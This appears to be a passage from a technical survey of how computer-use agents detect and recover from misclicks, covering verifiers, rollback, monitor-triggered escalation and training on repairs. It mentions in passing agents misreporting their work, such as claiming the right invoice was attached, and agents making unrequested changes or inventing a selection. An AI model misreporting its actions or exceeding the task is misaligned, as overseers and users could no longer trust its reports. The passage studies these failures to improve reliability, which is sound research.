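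With a 5% misclick rate, a 5% false-rejection rate and independent proposals, this verifier raises success over 50 steps from 30% to 40%. If R stayed at 0.54, success would be 56%. Developers therefore can't measure a pre-click check and a repair method separately and combine the results as if both worked on the same errors.

### Checking the result of a click

A verifier has more evidence after a click than before it. *VisCritic* (2026) compares the screenshots from before and after an action and estimates whether it succeeded, how much progress it made and what kind of error occurred. The agent can then continue, try again or go back.

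Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested such a check on phone tasks in *BacktrackAgent*. They used Mobile3M, a recorded map of app screens that includes the page each tap leads to. A rule flags any tap that leaves the page unchanged. A trained model, the "judger", compares the pages before and after an action and decides whether it helped. If the rule flags the action or the judger decides it didn't help, another model, the "reflector", proposes a different action to take on the previous page.

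With the same action generator, these checks raised task success from 48.5% to 54.1%. Removing the judger lowered success by 5.3 points, and removing the rule lowered it by 0.5. The benefit would probably be smaller in live software, because the recorded map lets the agent return freely to the previous page without lasting effects.

Wu and colleagues also report that about 19.5% of the agent's first actions were wrong. The checks caught 43.6% of these and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the right actions. The reflector corrected 28% of the wrong actions it received and spoiled 28% of the right ones. (The paper gives a correction rate of 39%, but this seems to include right actions that stayed right after a false alarm.) Overall, the checks repaired 2.4% of all actions and spoiled 0.8%, for a gain of 1.6 percentage points.

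A small gain per step becomes larger over a task. In the main comparison, accuracy in selecting elements rose from 83.2% to 84.9% per step. The tasks average 4.8 steps, so the independent-error model predicts a rise of about 4.3 points in the share of runs with every element right. The actual rise was 4.35 points. Both the measure and the model count a run as wrong after any error, so the close match doesn't show that errors are fatal in practice.

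The 28% correction rate is further evidence that retries are not independent of first attempts. The agent's first attempt was right on 80.5% of all steps, but its retries seldom succeeded after the checks detected an error. If they had succeeded 80.5% of the time, checking would have corrected 6.8% of all actions instead of 2.4%.

Most of the gain in task success depended on giving the judger and reflector the page that follows a tap. When they received only the earlier page with the tapped element outlined, the gain fell from 5.65 points to 0.7, and accuracy per step dropped slightly. A check before the tap would have roughly the same limited information. The test involved one small model, but it suggests that preventing an error is harder than recognising it from its result.

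Even checking the resulting page doesn't always help. BacktrackAgent was better at tapping than an earlier agent of similar size, but about two points worse at typing. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the page changing little after text entry and to the reflector's tendency to replace the typed words with words from the task.

### False alarms as agents improve

A false alarm after a click does more harm than one before it, because the agent may undo correct work. The problem also gets worse as agents improve, because there are fewer errors to repair and more correct actions to spoil. If BacktrackAgent's detection, correction and spoiling rates held for a better agent, the checks would do more harm than good once fewer than about 7% of its actions were wrong.

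Stronger verifiers catch more errors, but they still have this problem. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues gave models two consecutive screenshots and a description of an action's goal, and asked whether the action had succeeded. The table also includes BacktrackAgent's checks for comparison. The last column assumes that 5% of actions are wrong.

| Verifier | Wrong actions caught (s) | Right actions flagged (a) | Share of alarms that would be false |
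|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 11.6% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 19.8% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 14.4% | 83% |
| Small model trained for graphical interfaces | 21.6% | 5.6% | 83% |
| BacktrackAgent's checks | 43.6% | 3.5% | 60% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. However, the first four rows may overstate how well the verifiers catch misclicks. The researchers created the failures by pairing a normal action with a description of something else, which may be easier to spot than a real misclick. Ordinary training on graphical interfaces may also leave an agent a poor judge of its own work. After such training, the small model in the table, a version of InternVL, missed more than three quarters of the failures, whereas the original InternVL2.5-8B missed about half.

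False alarms also use up the step limit. If a verifier flagged 11.6% of correct clicks, and the agent spent one step undoing each flagged click and another repeating it, a 50-step task would take about 13 extra steps. This assumes every undo works. An agent that closed a dialog or pressed Back in the wrong place could turn a false alarm into a real error.

### Forecasting and rollback together

*PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) checks phone actions both before and after they are taken. Before each action, a small model predicts where the buttons and other elements will be on the next screen, and PrecogUI avoids actions that seem likely to lead to a pop-up, a blank screen or no change. After the action, it compares the new screen with the previous one and has a language model judge the outcome. If little has changed, it tries another way of specifying the position. If the wrong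 screen has appeared, it goes back and blocks the action that led there.

Kang and colleagues added the parts one at a time on long tasks, with and without disturbances such as pop-ups and freezes.

| Version | Success with disturbances | Success without disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 41.5% | 70.9% |
| With a memory of earlier successes and problems | 52.1% | 74.8% |
| With forecasts before acting | 61.8% | 77.1% |
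| With monitoring and rollback after acting | 68.4% | 79.2% |

The right-hand column is the better guide to misclicks, because most of the disturbances come from outside the agent. In that column, forecasting added 2.3 points and rollback added 2.1. The ablation doesn't show how many wrong taps each part caught, so any effect per step is an inference. The order in which the parts were added may also matter, since the memory might already have prevented some errors that the forecasts would have caught.

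The forecasts don't show whether an action is right for the task. PrecogUI favours actions with large predicted layout changes, unless they look risky. If the task is to save a draft, clicking "Save draft" might show only a brief notice, while clicking "Send" by mistake might close the whole message window. The forecast could therefore favour "Send", even though that click can't be undone.

PrecogUI attempted a recovery in 12.4% to 18.6% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks. A recovery returns the agent to a stable point from which it can continue, by navigating back or restoring a saved state of the simulated phone. Recovery succeeded in 69.7% to 73.1% of those episodes. PrecogUI had to restart the task from the beginning in 1.8% to 2.7% of all episodes.

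The recovery rate of roughly 71% counts only the errors that PrecogUI noticed, so it overstates R. If a monitor caught 44% of errors, as BacktrackAgent's did, and the agent recovered from 71% of those, R would be about 0.31. With a 5% misclick rate, that would raise success over 50 steps from 8% to 17%. Kang and colleagues also excluded making purchases and sending messages, so R would be lower still in work that involves them.

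### The cost of checking every click

Checking every click can take longer than the work itself. BacktrackAgent needed 1.9 seconds per step, about twice as long as it took without checks. AdaGround's checks would add about 12 seconds per click. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 482 calls per task in *OSWorld 2.0*. If 27% of them were clicks, as was typical in that benchmark, checking at that pace would add roughly 27 minutes to each task.

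The delay can also cause misclicks, since the screen may change before the click lands. A 12-second check would nearly triple the 6.5-second average delay that Xu measured.

Too much attention to errors can also waste effort. Bu and colleagues found that their agent sometimes reflected more than it needed to and used up its budget. They also trained a model on 100,000 examples, varying the share that reflected on mistakes. Success on OSWorld was highest, at 21.4%, when that share was 10%, and fell to 14.8% at 30%, lower than with no such examples.

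### Calling a stronger model only when needed

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by letting a small agent work alone until there are signs of trouble. Two small text classifiers read the agent's reasoning and actions after every step. The "stuck monitor" looks for repetition and lack of progress, and hands control to a stronger model when it finds them. The "milestone monitor" looks for points where the agent seems to have finished part of the task. At those points, the stronger model compares the current screenshot with an earlier one and takes over if the work has gone off course.

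The table shows results on OSWorld with EvoCUA-8B as the small agent and Kimi K2.5 as the stronger model.

| Arrangement | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B alone | 43.3% | $0.022 |
| Checks at fixed intervals (best of every 3, 5 or 7 steps) | 55.1% | about $0.07 |
| Checks when a monitor calls for them | 58.2% | $0.051 |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 60.1% | $0.132 |

Selective checking came within two points of the stronger model's success rate at about 40% of its cost. Using both monitors together worked better than using either alone. The advantage over checking at fixed intervals was larger on WebArena, a set of web tasks, where the success rates were 58.8% for selective checking and 52.5% for fixed intervals. Those runs took only about ten steps, so a check at a fixed interval could easily come too early or too late.

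Wei and colleagues measured only final success, which makes the effect of checking hard to isolate. Besides judging the small agent's work, the stronger model, Kimi K2.5, carried out 40.5% of the steps and took part in 48% of the tasks. Sending it a random 48% of tasks would have given a success rate of about 51%, so choosing when to call it seems to have added roughly seven percentage points.

The monitors are better at finding loops than silent errors. Measured against labels from a larger model, the stuck monitor caught 92% of the stuck periods, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The milestone monitor found only 65% of the milestones, and 59% of its alarms were correct. If an agent attaches the wrong invoice and writes that it attached the right one, the monitors receive that false statement as input. Catching the error then depends on the milestone monitor triggering a check and the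 stronger model detecting the error in the screenshot.

Neither monitor can stop a misclick on "Send", because both act only after the step is over. A developer could add a slower check before the few clicks that might have permanent effects, where a false rejection would usually cause only a delay. This check has to look up which element is at the chosen coordinates rather than rely on the agent's description of the click, because an agent that aims for "Save draft" but picks coordinates on "Send" will describe a harmless action.

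## Does training on mistakes teach agents to recover?

A verifier slows the agent down and may miss the same errors as the agent. Developers can instead train the agent on runs that include mistakes and their corrections. Agents trained this way recover more often, but the benefit shrinks the longer an error goes uncorrected. Too many such examples also make an agent more likely to treat correct steps as mistakes.

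### What successful recordings leave out

Developers often train computer-use agents on recordings of completed tasks. The model learns to produce each action from the instruction, the earlier actions and the current screenshot. If a recording contains no mistakes, checking the previous action never changes what the next one should be. The model also gets no practice in the situations that follow its own mistakes, as in the imitation-learning problem described earlier.

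Ordinary training on graphical interfaces can also weaken skills that a model already had. In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu and colleagues asked models to choose the action that would undo a given action. InternVL2.5-8B chose correctly 48.3% of the time before this training and 40.7% afterward. When the training also included exercises in checking, undoing and retrying actions, it chose correctly 93.8% of the time.

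Comparisons between finished models are less clear. Bang and colleagues suspect that specialised training weakens recovery, but Lim and colleagues' phone results are mixed. The general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B kept 80% of its success rate after an error, while three specialised models of similar size kept 67%, 77% and 89%. These models differ in many ways, so a fairer test would train copies of one model on different data.

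### More successes or more repairs?

Hu and colleagues ran such a test with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the small open model that put five events in the wrong calendar. They trained one copy on clean recordings and another on the same amount of text from repairs made with a method called ReRail. They counted a recovery when a model finished the task without a hint, starting from one of 571 wrong states that the original model had reached.

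| Training | Tasks completed from a clean start | Error awareness | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.2% | 19.8% | 0.35% |
| More successes | 13.8% | 22.2% | 0.35% |
| Verified repairs (ReRail) | 24.5% | 31.9% | 10.33% |

Further training on successful attempts made the model better at its tasks, but its recoveries stayed at 2 out of 571. Training on repairs raised them to 59.

The repair-trained copy is also better at ordinary work, which could explain some of its recoveries, but a rough count suggests that it doesn't explain all of them. The wrong states came from 167 of the 184 tasks, and the original model had failed each of those 167 three times. The success-trained copy completes about 25 tasks per run from a clean start, so at least 8 of them are among the 167. Yet it finished at most 2 of the 167 when it took over just after the error. The repair-trained copy completes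 about 45 tasks per run, at least 28 of them among the 167, and it finished 27 from just after the error. The error therefore took away most of the success-trained copy's ability to do these tasks, and much less of the repair-trained copy's. The comparison is approximate because a takeover starts with part of the work already done.

The trained model's recovery rate fell from 16.2% just after the error to 14.3% after 5 steps, 9.7% after 10, 5.0% after 15, and zero after 20 and 25. When Hu and colleagues had it take over from Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B, it again recovered only when fewer than 20 steps had passed since the error. Across all three sets, it recovered in none of the 259 states at 20 or 25 steps.

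The paper attributes this limit to the agent's memory of 20 screenshots. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B had recovered from three of those states at depth 20. ReRail also discards any wrong state from which no repair succeeds, so the training data may contain few examples of late repairs.

At smaller depths, the trained model could recover more often than Kimi-K3, a much stronger agent that completes 66.9% of the tasks from a clean start. The trained model recovered from 26 of Kimi-K3's 175 wrong states, while Kimi-K3 recovered from 21. Part of this advantage may come from switching models, since a different model may not repeat Kimi-K3's misreading.

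### How to make a repair example

Agents seldom repair serious errors unaided, so developers can't simply collect recordings of repairs. ReRail produces them in five steps:

1. It links OSWorld tasks so that the agent must work out in one program a value that it needs in the next. Software carries out the correct solution and records every intermediate value.
2. Six agents attempt the linked tasks. ReRail compares each failed run with the recorded values to find the root-cause step.
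3. Software corrects unrelated earlier slips and replays the run to a point up to 25 steps after the root cause.
4. The model that will later be trained tries to finish the task with hints. It gets eight attempts knowing which step was wrong, eight more with the conflicting evidence, and eight more with the affected records. If all 24 fail, a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Terra, gets one attempt. ReRail keeps the first result that passes the final check.
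5. ReRail removes the hints. The model then trains on the instruction, the faulty history and the successful repair.

This produced 8,577 repairs. The model made 78% of them itself, so it could carry out many repairs once it knew where to look, though it needed up to 24 attempts. Removing the hints from the training examples was important. When Hu and colleagues left them in, recovery without hints was only 7.4%, and success from a clean start was 11.1%. They explain that the model had come to rely on help it didn't get in the test.

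RoTS, the training method from Bu and colleagues, also provokes new errors. Three agents each attempt a task four times. The method arranges each agent's runs as a tree whose branches share their opening steps, then extends the tree over 32 rounds. On successful branches, a critic looks for screens where the agent is likely to choose a wrong action, and the agent tries again from there. On failed branches, another model compares the run with neighbouring runs, locates the error and writes advice. Software replays the run up to the wrong state, and a recovery agent continues with that advice.

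In one case, an agent had finished changing a computer's language settings and only needed to stop. On a branch where a mistake was provoked, it removed English from the language list, which the user had not asked for. The recovery agent followed advice to restore English and completed the task.

RoTS then removes the wrong actions from the training targets but keeps them in the history, so the model learns what to do after a mistake without learning to make it. The advice is not part of the training input. Bu and colleagues ran this on 20,000 tasks at a cost of about $48,100 and trained their models on 800,000 single steps. In 80,000 of those steps, the agent identifies an earlier error and plans a correction.

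Wu and colleagues relied largely on constructed errors. One method takes a recording of a successful phone task and changes the goal so that a correct action becomes wrong. For example, a recording that opens one calendar app could be paired with a request to use another. The next screenshot is real, and a language model writes the reasoning for recognising and correcting the mistake. Another method inserts a tap that does nothing before a correct action.

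Constructed errors are easy to produce because nobody has to replay a run, but they only cover mistakes made one step earlier. The method also relies on the Back button restoring the previous screen exactly, so the model doesn't learn what to do when the screen comes back different.

*GUI-Reflection* adds a later training stage in which the model makes its own errors in live phone apps. For each error, a language model labels the action that would have avoided it and the action that repairs it. On a set of harder phone tasks, the success rate was 14.6% without examples of reflection, 23.6% with constructed errors and 34.7% when the live stage was added. These figures measure final success, so some of the gain from the live stage may come from making fewer errors rather than repairing more.

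### Human errors and agents' errors

Recordings of people at work also contain mistakes, so they would be a convenient source of examples of how to correct them. Bu and colleagues compared the two sources by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on sets of 100,000 steps. The takeover column gives the share of GUI-RobustEval tasks that the model finished.

| Ordinary steps | Steps that reflect on an error | Takeover success | OSWorld success |
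|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 from people | None | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| 90,000 from people | 10,000 on people's errors | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| 90,000 from people | 10,000 on agents' errors | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| 90,000 from agents | 10,000 on agents' errors | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Replacing a tenth of the data raised takeover success by eight points. Bu and colleagues explain that people and agents make different errors, so practice on human slips prepares an agent for the wrong situations. That is probably true, but the repairs also differed. A capable model wrote the RoTS repairs with the help of advice, and better repairs could explain part of the gain.

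The agents' errors also came from OpenCUA-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-Plus, not from the model being trained. The experiment therefore supports training on similar agents' errors, but leaves open whether a model's own errors would help more.

### Too much self-correction

OSWorld success fell from 21.4% to 14.8% when Bu and colleagues raised the share of reflective steps from 10% to 30%. The total stayed at 100,000 steps, so the number of ordinary steps fell from 90,000 to 70,000. That reduction probably explains little of the drop in success. Using ten times as much data raised success by 15 points, so losing about a fifth of the ordinary steps should lower it by roughly two.

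The more likely cause is that the agent learned to assume too often that something had gone wrong. In one run, an agent trained with RoTS had to find men's large short-sleeve shirts with a discount of at least 50%. When the page did not load completely, the agent mistook it for the wrong page and pressed Back twice, although it could have continued from where it was.

Training can make an agent both better at noticing errors and more prone to false alarms. After the extra exercises in *GUI-Reflection*, the model caught 93.5% of failed actions, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training. But it also judged 18.4% of successful actions to have failed, compared with 5.6%. At these rates, if 5% of an agent's actions failed, about 79% of its alarms would be false.

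A recovery test can hide the harm from needless corrections because every case in it contains an error. Hu and colleagues trained a version of their model on linked tasks without the recorded solutions and the checks built on them. It recovered in 13.0% of cases, more than the full version's 10.3%, but it completed only 17.2% of tasks from a clean start, compared with the full version's 24.5%. They found that it redid earlier work indiscriminately, which helps when something is certain to be wrong but does damage when there is no error.

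### Reinforcement learning

The methods so far mostly teach a model to copy good actions. In reinforcement learning, the model proposes several actions, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Lim and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-VL-4B using recorded phone states. A reward model scored the proposed actions, which were never carried out on a phone. They report recovery separately from success on a clean start, which many such studies don't do.

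| Training data | Success from a clean start | Success just after an error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| General interface data only | 23.1% | 16.9% |
| Only states just after an error | 18.5% | 30.8% |
| 40% general, 35% just after an error, 25% just before | 27.7% | 26.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that training only on errors makes the model too specialised and mixing the data largely avoids this. But the percentages match a test of only 65 cases, so training only on error states added six recoveries and lost just one success from a clean start.

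It is also unclear what the model learned from the scores. In a separate test, the reward model picked the better of two recovery actions in only 49 of 100 pairs, no better than guessing. The improvement may be real, but confirming it would require a larger test and a reward model that can identify good recovery actions.

The same study argues that reinforcement learning on graphical interfaces helps agents use written reasoning to recover. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, which had this training, recovered from 26 of 80 errors without reasoning and 30 with it. Qwen3-VL-32B, which did not, recovered from 24 without reasoning and 14 with it. But when the agents started without an error, reasoning also raised GUI-Owl's successes from 45 to 50 and lowered Qwen's from 29 to 9, so the difference seems to come from how well each model reasons about interfaces in general.

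### Misclicks or planning errors?

These gains could come from better repair of misclicks, of bad plans, or of both. Bu and colleagues compare their larger model, RoTS-32B, with the average of other agents for each type of error. RoTS-32B did 7.5 points better after missed clicks, 9.2 after clicks on the wrong element, 8.2 after work on the wrong object and 7.4 after misunderstanding the task. Because the gains are similar across error types, they may mean only that RoTS-32B is a better agent overall. The averages also include depth 0, which makes this explanation more plausible.

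Its results by depth suggest that training helps more with older errors. RoTS-32B kept 84% of its success rate at depth 1 and 67% at depth 5, while OpenCUA-32B kept 82% and 57%. The pattern is not consistent, because the smaller RoTS-7B already had a clear advantage over OpenCUA-7B at depth 1, though not over UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

Including longer repairs in the training data also helped. Without any reflective steps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B finished 12.1% of the takeover cases. This rose to 15.5% with repairs that completed the task within two steps, 20.7% with repairs of up to five steps, and 22.1% with repairs of any length. Repairs of up to two steps therefore produced about a third of the full gain.

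ReRail clearly taught the model to do more than immediately retry missed clicks. The original model never recovered at depths of 5 to 15, while the trained model recovered in 32 of 309 cases. One case involved an error that better clicking could not have fixed. Kimi-K3 had to reorder a user's usual meal, but it searched for the restaurant without checking past orders and later made up a selection. When the trained model took over just after the search, it opened the past orders and found that half of them included the same salad.

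The only result that isolates misclicks comes from the earlier test in which Wu and colleagues had models retry their missed clicks. The model with ordinary training corrected 6% of its misses on the next attempt, while the reflection-trained model corrected 19% on the next attempt and 30% after two. Three independent tries without feedback would have corrected only 15%, so the reflection-trained model made some use of the information about its misses.

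A verifier is also more useful when retries are more likely to succeed. In the earlier example of an agent with a 5% misclick rate, checking each click raised success over 50 steps to only 11% when 8% of retries hit the target. If 19% of retries hit the target, success would rise to about 17%, still far below the 44% that independent retries would give.
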